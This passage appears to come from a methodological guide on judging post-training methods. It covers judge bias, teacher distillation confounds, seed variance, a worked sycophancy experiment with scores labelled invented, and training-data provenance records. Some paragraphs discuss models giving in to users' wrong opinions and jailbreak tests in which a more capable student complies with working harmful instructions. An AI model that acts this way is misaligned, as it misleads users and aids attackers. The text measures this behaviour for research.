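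A judge unrelated to the teacher still has its own biases. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges shared a bias related to response length and the fourth lacked it, a difference that an overall figure for agreement with people can hide. Using several judges helps, but the results then depend on which judges are chosen. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, replacing a panel balanced across model families with other panels changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes. Researchers should therefore choose the panel before seeing any results. They should also publish each judge's scores separately, because an average would hide it if the method won only under judges related to its teacher.

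*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Including accurate judges helped more than adding families did. A panel also multiplies the number of judge calls, and judges that share a bias will outvote one that doesn't.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem if a program does the checking. Giving a model judge a list of objective criteria isn't enough. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether programs passed particular tests, and most judges were more likely to wrongly pass a failing program if they had written it themselves than if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, although it judged 97% of all the tests correctly. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective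 criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

Automatic checks work for mathematics, code and simple formatting instructions, but they can't measure whether a reply is tactful or whether a model is honest about its reasons. Human raters are the usual alternative to a model judge for these qualities, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two annotators with graduate training gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs, even after the researchers excluded a third annotator on quality grounds. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) therefore treats human labels as a noisy target rather than as the truth.

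### How imitated style misled human raters

People can also mistake a teacher's style for its ability. In 2023, for example, developers of several open models claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT by fine-tuning on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

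About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. But training on broad conversations had not improved the students over their base models on tests of knowledge, factual recall and coding, and had sometimes made them worse. The students had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and raters who lacked time or the relevant expertise missed the errors.

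Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia brought a student close to ChatGPT on that kind of question. Later distillation results fit this finding better than the paper's pessimistic title. For example, DeepSeek's distilled students made large gains on automatically checked mathematics and coding problems, and style alone can't explain those gains. These students also had stronger base models and 800,000 training samples, many with worked reasoning. Imitation can therefore transfer real ability, but high ratings from people or model judges don't show that it has.

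Length is the easiest part of style to control. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines length bias as favouring longer responses that are no better, or even worse. One correction is to fit the judge's votes with a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{method wins})}{P(\text{baseline wins})} = q + b\,(\text{method's length} - \text{baseline's length})$$

The intercept $q$ estimates the method's advantage when both answers are equally long. Adjusting for length can overcorrect, because an answer is sometimes longer for good reason, such as including a necessary warning. It also doesn't correct for other features of style. AlpacaEval 2.0 was meant to reduce the influence of length, but four of the six pairs of students in the main leakage experiment still had leakage scores of 18% to 20% on it.

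A researcher can have an unrelated model rewrite both arms' answers in one neutral style before they are judged. The rewriter may introduce errors or correct existing ones, so someone should check a sample for changes in content. Reporting scores from before and after rewriting shows how much of the gain depends on presentation.

### The teacher's score as a reference line

Any chart of the students' scores should include the teacher's score, measured under the same conditions. If a student scores below the teacher, copying could explain the whole gain. If it scores higher, something beyond copying the teacher's typical answers has probably contributed, though not necessarily the new method.

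A student model may outscore its teacher because the teacher's answers were filtered before training. Suppose a teacher answers two-choice questions correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority answer from five attempts is then right 68% of the time. A student that learned to reproduce those majority answers would beat the teacher's single-attempt score by 8 points through imitation alone. A chart comparing the two models should therefore also show the teacher's score with majority voting.

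A student may also beat its teacher because its base model was already strong. Some students in the delta-learning experiments matched or beat their teachers on a benchmark before training, so the chart should also show the untrained student's score. Even with simple distillation, a student can sometimes outperform its teacher. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), a judge that played no part in training gave a smaller ranking model 0.771 after distillation and its teacher 0.577. The proposed reason is that the smaller model couldn't learn its teacher's more erratic errors.

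Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) say in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, substantially surpasses its teacher, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions. They present this as evidence that their techniques "go beyond distillation".

| Benchmark | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
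| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 is ahead on the first two benchmarks and behind on the other eleven in the full comparison. Its mathematical ability is probably real rather than a result of memorised answers, because it also did well on maths competition papers from November 2024. Those papers appeared after the developers had collected their training data, and the developers ran the test only after they had finalised the training settings.

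The cause is harder to identify because Phi-4's training data included much more than GPT-4o's typical answers. The developers generated several answers to each collected question, discarded questions that were too easy or whose answers were too inconsistent, and used the most common answer to select solutions. They tested generated code by running it. They also collected tens of millions of existing problems and solutions, and found human-written questions substantially more useful than synthetic ones.

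"Beyond distillation" is a fair description of the whole Phi-4 recipe, but the comparison with GPT-4o can't show which part mattered. To isolate the post-training method, researchers would need to train the same pretrained Phi-4 with plain SFT on the same filtered data. They would need another run on unfiltered answers to isolate the effect of the filters.

The teacher's measured score may be inaccurate. Abdin and colleagues note that their evaluation software gave Llama 3.3 a score of 66.3 on MATH, compared with 77 in Meta's own report, perhaps because it required a strict answer format. A much smaller formatting penalty for GPT-4o would erase Phi-4's lead of 5.8 points. A student could also outscore its teacher by luck, because scores on small tests are noisy. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), a later model in the series scored 63.1 on AIME 2025 with a standard deviation of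 6.3.

### Reading alignment scores beside capability scores

A better teacher can also raise a student's alignment score just by making the student more capable. Consider a sycophancy test in which the user insists on a wrong answer. If the student knows the right answer to a share $k$ of the questions, its rate of giving in is

$$P(\text{gives in}) = k\,g_{\text{known}} + (1-k)\,g_{\text{unknown}}$$

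where the two $g$ terms are its rates of giving in when it does and doesn't know the answer. Suppose two students both give in 20% of the time when they know the answer and 70% of the time when they don't. The one that knows 60% of the answers gives in on 40% of the questions, and the one that knows 80% gives in on 30%. The second student looks less sycophantic, although the two react to pressure in exactly the same way.

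One solution is to ask each question first without pressure from the user, then compare the students only on questions that both answered correctly. This discards data and limits the result to easier questions, but it separates knowledge from willingness to contradict the user. Tests of truthfulness have a similar problem, because a model may repeat a misconception out of ignorance. Where researchers can't filter the questions this way, they should at least report a knowledge or reasoning score next to each alignment score.

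Greater capability can also lower a student's score on a safety test. If a jailbreak test counts an attack as successful only when the reply would be useful to an attacker, an incompetent student passes by giving useless instructions. After training by a better teacher, it may comply just as often but give instructions that work. Researchers can detect this by scoring compliance and usefulness separately. Blank and colleagues found that the larger of two Qwen models was far more sycophantic, which is another reason not to assume that alignment scores rise with capability.

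A capability control tests this explanation. The researcher fine-tunes another student on the same teacher's answers to mathematics or coding problems, leaving out anything about honesty, safety or character. If this control student's alignment score rises as much as that of the student trained with the new alignment method, greater capability or general imitation of the teacher could explain the gain. If only the student trained with the new method improves, and the two have similar capability scores, the alignment data or method is the more likely cause. The researcher still needs a teacher-matched baseline to separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

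## A worked experiment that combines the controls

Suppose a team has a new post-training method for making an 8-billion-parameter chat model less sycophantic. To separate the method's effect from the teacher's, the team crosses two methods (plain SFT and the new one) with three label sources: a strong teacher, the student itself and a weaker teacher. This gives six training arms, and the team also scores the untrained student, for seven scores in total.

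### Setting up the study

In every training prompt, a user states a wrong opinion. The label source writes two answers and picks the one that gives in less to that opinion. The new method trains on both answers and SFT trains only on the chosen one, so both methods get the same help from each source. The team also matches prompts, tuning effort and training steps.

For the self-labelled arms, a frozen copy of the untrained student writes and picks the answers. The other two sources are outside models. The team tests both for sycophancy to decide which is strong and which is weak, since the larger model may be more sycophantic.

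The test consists of multiple-choice questions that the untrained student answers correctly without pressure from a user. A simulated user then insists on a wrong option, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the student keeps the right answer. A program reads the chosen option, so the test needs no judge. The team also asks every trained student the same questions without the user's opinion, to check that it still knows the answers.

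The sycophancy study by Irpan and colleagues comes close to this design, but it ran DPO only on the student's own answers, so it can't show whether DPO's effect depends on the source of the answers. It also reports only the best run for each method from a search over learning rates. Its intervals, about one point either side, account for the choice of test questions but not for variation from retraining the model.

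### What each cell rules out

These scores extend the invented example from the opening section. The untrained student scores 50.

| Invented scores | Strong teacher | Student itself | Weaker teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SFT | 70 | 51 | 44 |
| New method | 74 | 57 | 53 |
| Method effect | 4 | 6 | 9 |

If the scores were free of noise, each cell would rule out a different explanation:

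| Cell | What it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained student (50) | The new method only looks good because SFT did damage |
| SFT, strong teacher (70) | The 24-point gain with the strong teacher comes mainly from the new method |
| SFT, own labels (51) | Any training on the student's own chosen answers would have produced the 57 |
| SFT, weaker teacher (44) | Imitating the weaker teacher would have produced the 53 |
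| New method, strong teacher (74) | The method adds nothing once the teacher is good |
| New method, own labels (57) | The method needs help from a better model |
| New method, weaker teacher (53) | Outside labels help only if a better model supplies them |

The method effect is largest with the weaker teacher, but most of it comes from avoiding the damage that SFT does. SFT on that teacher's answers lowered the student's score by 6 points, while the new method raised it by 3. A developer can choose not to train on a weak teacher, so the practical gain is 3 points rather than 9. With the student's own labels, the new method raised the score by 7 points over the untrained student, while SFT raised it by only 1.

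The interaction between method and teacher is 4 − 9 = −5, as in the opening example. Whether the study supports any of these readings depends on how much the scores would change if the team repeated the training.

### How much repeated runs differ

If a model samples its answers at random, its score varies between runs of the same test. Scores also vary between training runs, because the random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) sets things like the order of the training examples.

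*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the first kind by testing nine models 20 times each without retraining them. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. But in its detailed results, which cover ten tests per model, the standard deviations are mostly between 3 and 8 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and mostly below 2 on MATH-500, which has 500. The figure of 15 may therefore be the range of scores rather than their standard deviation.

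This noise was large enough to account for some published gains. The Open-RS developers reported that RL improved their models' scores by 10 to 15% on several mathematics benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested one of these models on AIME 2024, it averaged 28.9, compared with 28.7 for the model it started from. Switching computing clusters could also change a score by up to 8 points, so the team should test every arm on the same hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten test runs on small benchmarks.

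Adding test questions or repeating the test reduces testing noise, but measuring training noise requires repeating the training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The test used no random sampling, so the differences came from training. These differences invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. Formatting may partly explain the low score, because 41% of that run's answers lacked the requested final line.

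Other studies found much less variation. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), three RL runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had standard deviations of 0.5 points or less on every benchmark. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with each of five methods. The standard deviations ranged from about 0.3 to 2.2 points when calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. Li used n, the number of runs, which gives slightly lower figures.

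At first, most methods in Li's runs gave identical scores for every seed, because a data-loading bug caused the seed to be ignored and the same model to be trained each time. A team that sees no variation across seeds should check that its runs really differ.

Safety and behaviour scores vary too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a small Llama model whose harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three RL runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant within its own run, even though one was negative. Significance over test questions therefore doesn't show that a second training run would lead to the same conclusion.

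Two runs aren't enough to measure the variation between runs. In *CaveBench* (2026), two runs of one preference method both scored 57.2 overall, while two runs of another scored 47.8 and 50.3. On one difficulty level, the second method's two runs scored 35.0 and 41.5.

### Adding intervals to the invented scores

Suppose the team trains each arm five times and finds a standard deviation of 3 points in every cell. This is within the published range, but a real team would have to measure it. The untrained student needs no retraining, so only the trained arm adds training noise when the two are compared. The half-widths of the 95% intervals are

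$$\text{gain over untrained: } 2.78 \times 3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 3.7$$

$$\text{method effect: } 2.31 \times 3\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 4.4$$

$$\text{interaction: } 2.12 \times 3\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{5}} \approx 5.7$$

The fractions under the square roots grow because the comparisons involve one, two and four trained cells. The first number in each product comes from the $t$-distribution, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from few runs. The calculation assumes the test is large enough to make testing noise negligible.

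| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method effect, strong teacher | 4 | −0.4 to 8.4 |
| Method effect, own labels | 6 | 1.6 to 10.4 |
| Method effect, weaker teacher | 9 | 4.6 to 13.4 |
| Interaction, strong against weaker teacher | −5 | −10.7 to 0.7 |
| New method with own labels, over untrained | 7 | 3.3 to 10.7 |
| New method with weaker teacher, over untrained | 3 | −0.7 to 6.7 |
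| SFT with weaker teacher, over untrained | −6 | −9.7 to −2.3 |

The new method beats SFT when both use the student's own labels and when both use the weaker teacher's. With only the student's own labels, it also improves on the untrained student. Replacing the weaker teacher with the strong one adds 26 points under SFT and 21 under the new method, far more than the noise.

The study can't establish that the method adds anything to a strong teacher's data, that its effect depends on the teacher, or that training on the weaker teacher's labels beats not training at all.

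The interval for the first of these effects only just includes zero. Pooling the variation from all six arms would narrow the interval for a method effect to ±3.9, and the interval for the effect with the strong teacher would then just exclude zero. But pooling assumes that all arms are equally noisy, which Li's results give reason to doubt. Correcting for testing three method effects would widen the intervals to ±5.7, and the interval for the self-labelled effect would then be only just above zero. The team should choose its analysis before seeing the scores.

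The conclusions also depend heavily on the standard deviation. At 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, the interval for a method effect would be ±6.4 points, and only the interval for the effect with the weaker teacher would exclude zero. At 0.5 points, the interval would be ±0.7, and the intervals for all comparisons in the table would exclude zero. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If one arm's five runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true value is 1.8 to 8.6.

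Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs per arm needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ when the standard deviation is $\sigma$:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 3, detecting the 4-point method effect takes about 12 runs per arm. The interaction involves twice as many cells, so the leading 2 becomes a 4, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 16 runs in each of four arms. These figures are rough too. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, makes similar calculations from six runs and treats them as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

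Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) subtracted the SFT score from the DPO score within each of five seeds. The average gain on its main measure was 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010 across seeds. In the sycophancy study, each SFT run could share its sampled labels and data order with one run of the new method. With five pairs, pairing narrows the interval only if paired scores correlate above about 0.3, because a paired analysis has fewer independent observations.

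### Four patterns and what they mean for frontier models

A different pattern of method effects would have justified a different claim about models that have no stronger teacher.

If the new method beats SFT only with the strong teacher, the team can recommend it for training a small model on a large model's outputs, but can't claim that it would improve frontier models. The method may still help there if the developer can build a better teacher for a particular skill, such as a specialist trained by RL on questions with known answers. Before concluding that self-labelling fails, the team should check how accurate the student's labels were.

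A gain with every source is the best evidence that the method would work on frontier models, because it doesn't depend on a better teacher. The invented scores suggest this pattern, though the effect with the strong teacher is uncertain. The team could claim that the method reduced sycophancy in this 8-billion-parameter student using only the student's own labels. The figure to quote for that claim is the 7-point self-labelled gain over the untrained student, not the 24-point gain with the strong teacher.

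Even this pattern doesn't show that the method works on much larger models, because the design never varies the student's size. On GSM8K, Li found that SFT did better than DPO and two of its variants at 3 billion parameters but worse than all of them at 7 billion. One variant, SimPO, went from last to first. Answer formatting explains some of this change. When the scorer accepted answers in any format, SimPO fell to fourth of five at 7 billion, though SFT was still last. Repeating the self-labelled arms on students of two or three sizes would show whether the method effect shrinks or reverses as students get larger.

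The method might also beat SFT only when the labels are weak or self-made. One explanation is that it is less sensitive to bad labels, which would be valuable at the frontier, where nobody can supply perfect ones. The team could test this by swapping some of the strong teacher's chosen and rejected answers. If so, the method effect should grow as the labels get worse. The team should also check that the new method beats the untrained student.

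The other explanation is that SFT with good labels leaves no room for improvement. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), SFT on correct answers cut a small model's sycophancy rate from 24% to 1% on a 100-question test, so no method could beat it by more than one percentage point. The team therefore needs a test on which the best SFT arm still makes many mistakes. The paper's SFT baseline took its targets from an answer key, which needs no teacher and could serve as a fourth label source for factual questions.

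In the last pattern, the new method does much better than the untrained student but no better than SFT with the same labels. The data then explains the gain, and a frontier developer has no reason to prefer the new method. SFT may still be useful if it works with the student's own labels. Matching can even reverse a result. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT could generalise better than RL when it used a carefully mixed dataset and the same budget of sampled answers.

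Two methods can differ even when an experiment finds no difference between them. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two ways of filtering training data, with five seeds each, and found scores less than a point apart. The paper warns against reading this as equivalence, because its experiment couldn't resolve effects that small. In the sycophancy study, an observed difference of zero would still be compatible with a 4-point gain or loss. To claim that the methods are within 2 points of each other, the team would need about 19 runs per arm, even if the observed difference were zero.

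### A version for a small budget

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. But the cost may be manageable at this scale. Li's 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and took about 5.5 hours for SFT and 6 for DPO on one H100 GPU. Thirty such runs would take about 170 hours and cost roughly $520 at Li's price of $3 an hour. Generating labels, tuning and testing would add to this, as would using larger training sets than Li's, which were small.

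A team limited to ten runs should train the two self-labelled arms five times each and compare them with the untrained student. With the invented scores, the team would find a method effect of 6 ± 4.4 and a total gain of 7 ± 3.7. These results matter most to a developer with no stronger model to use as a teacher.

The smaller study can no longer show how much a strong teacher would add, whether the method works with another model's text, or whether its effect depends on the label source. If the method fails, the reason will also be unclear, because the study lacks the strong-teacher arms that would help distinguish a useless method from poor labels.

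If the team has already published a gain with a strong teacher and wants to know whether the gain came from distillation, it should use the ten runs for the two strong-teacher arms instead. That would measure the method's effect with that teacher but provide no evidence about training without one.

Running all six arms once would take even less compute, but it would give no estimate of the training noise. Even if the team knew that the standard deviation was 3 points, each method effect would have an interval of ±8.3 points. Only the interval for the 9-point effect would exclude zero, and that effect is mostly avoided damage.

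## Reporting which models produced the training data

A team that runs its own controlled experiment knows what each teacher contributed, but someone reading a finished paper has only what the paper reports, which often isn't enough to tell whether the method or a strong teacher produced the gain. A provenance record supplies the missing information by stating which model or person produced each part of the training data and evaluation.

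### What to record

A useful record has six entries for each training stage:

- Prompts: who or what wrote them, and whether a model rewrote or selected them.
- Responses: the exact model and version. If the student wrote them, which checkpoint.
- Labels and rewards: the critic, program or person that supplied them.
- Filters: the models and programs that removed examples, and the thresholds they applied.
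- Sampling settings: temperature, length limit, instructions, and whether a reasoning mode was on.
- Counts: how many outputs the teacher produced and how many the researchers kept.

Two further entries cover the whole study: the judge, and any known synthetic data in the base model's training.

Versions matter because models with nearly the same name can be very different teachers, as Su and colleagues' results for two releases of DeepSeek-R1 suggest. Prompts need their own entry because getting good ones is, in Lambert's view, now often the hardest part of building an SFT dataset. Without the counts, researchers can't build a baseline that gets the same amount of help from the teacher.

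If a developer doesn't name the teacher model, readers can't assume it was the best one available. According to Lambert, the teams behind the leading open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

### A record for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can fill in most of a record of which models produced the training data. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, as described in the paper *Olmo 3*.

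| Stage | Prompts or source text | Responses or new text | Labels, rewards and filters | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text | None added | Topic classifier trained on labels from Llama, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Web pages, Wikipedia, Reddit, existing problems | Qwen3, Qwen2.5-32B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, plus public traces from QwQ, Gemini and others | Programs check some answers | 100 billion tokens |
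| Long-context training | Scientific PDFs, midtraining data | Tasks written by OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Filter based on how far a file compresses | 50 billion tokens |
| SFT | Mostly public prompt collections | QwQ-32B (78%), DeepSeek-R1 (12%), others (10%) | Test cases from GPT-4.1, programs that check instructions | 2.27 million examples |
| DPO | Mostly public prompt collections | Qwen3-32B (chosen), Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) | The larger model's answer always wins | 200,000 prompts |
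| RL | Public problems, some chat prompts rewritten by GPT-4.1 | The student | Programs, with Qwen3-32B scoring chat answers | 104,869 prompts |
| Evaluation | Public benchmarks | The student | Mostly programs, with a model judge for AlpacaEval 2 | – |

The SFT percentages come from adding up the dataset's categories. QwQ-32B generated about 1.77 million of the 2.27 million responses, so this stage is mainly distillation from that one model. The paper's main text doesn't say who or what wrote the last 10% of responses, nearly all of which come from two public datasets.

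Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses for DPO and then supplied the reward for chat prompts, which were about a fifth of the prompts in RL. This overlap is easy to miss in a long paper, but listing the stages side by side makes it visible. DPO trained the student to write more like Qwen3-32B, and RL then rewarded it for chat answers that Qwen3-32B scored highly. The chat reward may therefore partly measure how well DPO worked.

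The table also understates DeepSeek-R1's influence. The RL data includes 3,000 mathematics problems from a set built by Su and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-R1 to help choose which problems to keep. A record that covers only a developer's own work will miss such influences unless it links to the records of the datasets the developer reused.

Even this unusually open release leaves gaps. The main text identifies the model that rewrote one set of mathematical web pages only as "Qwen3", a family that includes both the strong and the weak model in the DPO pairs. For programming problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers per prompt, but the description doesn't state how many answers failed the tests. The RL settings are more complete. The team had the starting checkpoint attempt each problem eight times at a temperature of 1.0 and dropped problems it solved more than 62.5% of the time.

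A record of the models that produced the training data also has to include those used for the starting checkpoint. Olmo 3 Instruct, the ordinary chat model, has its own SFT data, but its training starts from the SFT version of the reasoning model. In a test on an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version, this starting point raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Someone who looked only at the Instruct data would see answers from GPT-4.1 and miss the two million reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

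### Hidden teachers in the base model

Many developers now add a midtraining stage, whose data can include other models' answers, and they may still call the result a base model, although the name suggests a model trained only on ordinary text. If a researcher starts from a model midtrained on such answers and uses only labels the student generates itself, the student has already been trained on the outputs of several other models, even though the experiment itself uses no teacher.

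In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, the developers label 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens as synthetic. That figure slightly overstates what models wrote, because 5 billion of those tokens come from Flan, a collection built by putting existing benchmark questions into templates. OpenAI's models wrote or edited about 7.7 billion tokens:

- GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit discussions into 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions.
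- GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote about 1 billion tokens of reasoning.
- GPT-4.1 edited another 0.85 billion tokens of existing mathematical reasoning.

To measure what the reasoning traces and instruction data contributed, the team ran midtraining with and without them, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens.

| Base model's score | Without traces and instructions | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 43.1 | 48.7 |
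| Code | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Question answering | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Average | 48.8 | 50.7 |

The 5.6-point gain in mathematics appears before post-training begins. The added data also differs from web text in subject and format, and the table reports one run of each mix, so the gain can't be attributed to the teacher alone. Still, it is as large as many gains that papers credit to a post-training method.

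An undisclosed teacher model can also make a later method look better than it is. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of their reasoning for tasks designed to teach habits such as backtracking and checking one's own work. The Olmo team chose these habits partly because earlier research had linked them to better results from RL. In a small test, a mix containing this data and reasoning about puzzles that a program can check led to a score of 13.6 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 6.3 for web text alone. If RL then reinforces backtracking, the model may have first learned it from another model's text.

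Olmo 3 RL-Zero is a set of models trained by RL directly from the base model. The developers made them because most open research on RL uses models whose earlier training data is secret. If that data contains benchmark questions, even meaningless rewards can seem to work as well as correct ones. To address this, the developers used a base model whose training data is known and removed RL problems that also appear in that data. But they had included reasoning traces in midtraining, partly to prepare the base model for these experiments. "Zero" means that no SFT stage comes before RL, but the student has still learned from o4-mini, QwQ and Gemini.

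Other base models raise the same problem:

- DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the pretraining data for R1's base model contained web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, though it hadn't added synthetic data on purpose.
- The Qwen3 students in Shrestha and Tessier's self-distillation experiments may have inherited a good deal from Qwen's largest model, which served as a teacher for the smaller ones.
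- Tice and colleagues (2026) deliberately pretrained models on documents by GPT-5 Mini and other generators. This case is easy to handle because the teachers are named and the study includes a model without the documents.

Accidental copying is the hardest kind to record. The Olmo team collected web pages until June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and nobody can list which of those pages a model wrote. Using an older base model, as DeepSeek did in its check with Qwen2-Math-7B, partly avoids this problem. Otherwise, the source should be recorded as "unknown".

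A self-labelling control measures how much a student gains during post-training, even if an undisclosed stronger model produced some of the student's earlier training data. But the gain is then weaker evidence of how the method would affect a frontier model, because the student may be recovering skills that the stronger model demonstrated in that data.

### What existing rules ask for

The main documentation formats predate the widespread use of model-written training data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, with questions about how the creators acquired each item and whether they inferred any of it from other data, for example with a model's guesses. A careful author could name a teacher model in the answers, but no question covers its version or sampling settings. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 and acknowledged that developers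 may be unable to share much about their training data. The cards have a short section on that data but no entry for a teacher model.

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, traced the origins and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. It also noted which ones contained model-generated text and which models had produced it. Its purpose was mainly legal and ethical, to help people find data they are allowed to use. It documents each dataset separately, so it doesn't show how a particular experiment combined datasets or who judged the result.

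Conference checklists mostly cover reproducibility, licences and the use of AI to write the paper. In 2025, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS added a question on whether the paper describes its use of language models where they are an important, original or non-standard part of the core method. A teacher that writes all the training data surely counts as important. But distillation is now so common that an author might not think to mention a model that filters data or generates prompts, and the question doesn't cover counts or versions.

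The most specific legal requirement is European. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including models released under open licences. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to alignment. Its section on synthetic data applies when a developer trains a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model", and it mentions distillation and AI feedback by name. The developer must:

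1. State whether it created such data or had someone create it.
2. Name the general-purpose models it used, if they are on the market, and link to their summaries where available.
3. Give information about any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones.

This would reveal many teachers, and readers could use the links to trace distillation from one model to the next. But the template has three gaps that matter for judging an experiment.

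If a developer downloads another model's answers as a public dataset, it reports them with its other public data instead of in the synthetic-data section. It has to name a public dataset only if that dataset exceeds 3% of all its public data of that type. A developer with 6 trillion tokens of public text would have to name datasets above 180 billion tokens. Olmo 3's midtraining mix is smaller than that, so a public collection of reasoning traces could shape a model's abilities yet appear only in a general description.

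The second gap is that the synthetic-data section leaves out models used to clean or enrich data, so it probably doesn't cover a teacher that only picks which problems to keep. Rewriting web pages with Qwen3, as the Olmo team did, could count as either new synthetic data or enrichment.

The template doesn't require developers to report proportions. They report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They also don't have to say which stage used which teacher, how many outputs they discarded or which model judged the results.

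The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In late 2026, readers should therefore find a summary for any newly released general-purpose model on the EU market, but not necessarily for an older one that researchers still use as a student. Whoever places a model on the market must publish the summary, so a paper about an unreleased student doesn't need one.

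### Useful examples from published papers

Authors can prevent a good deal of confusion without a new standard by grouping the models they compare by source of supervision. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), a paper from Meta, divides its comparison table into models trained without supervision from an outside model, which include its own, models distilled from a stronger one, and proprietary models. Readers can see which of the other models learned from ChatGPT or GPT-4, and can compare the new method with models that had similar supervision.

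A label like "non-distilled" is most useful with a definition. It could mean that no other model wrote the responses, that no other model was used in post-training, or that the base model's training data contained no known synthetic data. Each definition is stricter than the one before, and few current models could meet the last.

Mistral's Magistral paper states in one sentence that the RL run on its larger model used no traces from an existing reasoning model. That rules out the most likely hidden source of reasoning, but not other kinds of help from models. A fuller statement would be "No other model wrote responses or assigned rewards, but Mistral Large 2 and an earlier RL-trained model helped select the problems."

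### Detecting distilled data afterwards

When a developer discloses nothing about its training data, an outsider can try to infer the source from the finished model. One popular clue is a model that claims to be Claude or ChatGPT, which Lambert explains as a natural result of SFT on text from the other model, where such phrases recur. But a student trained on another model's output may not show this clue, because developers can filter the data, as the Olmo team did when it removed responses that mentioned other model developers. A student can also pick up such phrases from web pages.

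*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic test for whether a particular question was in the student's distillation data. The auditor has the question but not the teacher's answer, so most older methods don't work. Those methods check whether a piece of text is unusually predictable to the model, but SFT trains the student to predict the answer, so the question itself may be no more predictable than before.

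The new method looks at how confidently the student answers:

1. Give the student the question and have it choose the likeliest token at every step.
2. Record the probability $p_i$ of each of the first $M$ tokens it writes.
3. Measure how far each probability falls below a reference value $\tau$, and average the results:

$$S(q) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\max(0,\ \tau - p_i)\big)^{\alpha}$$

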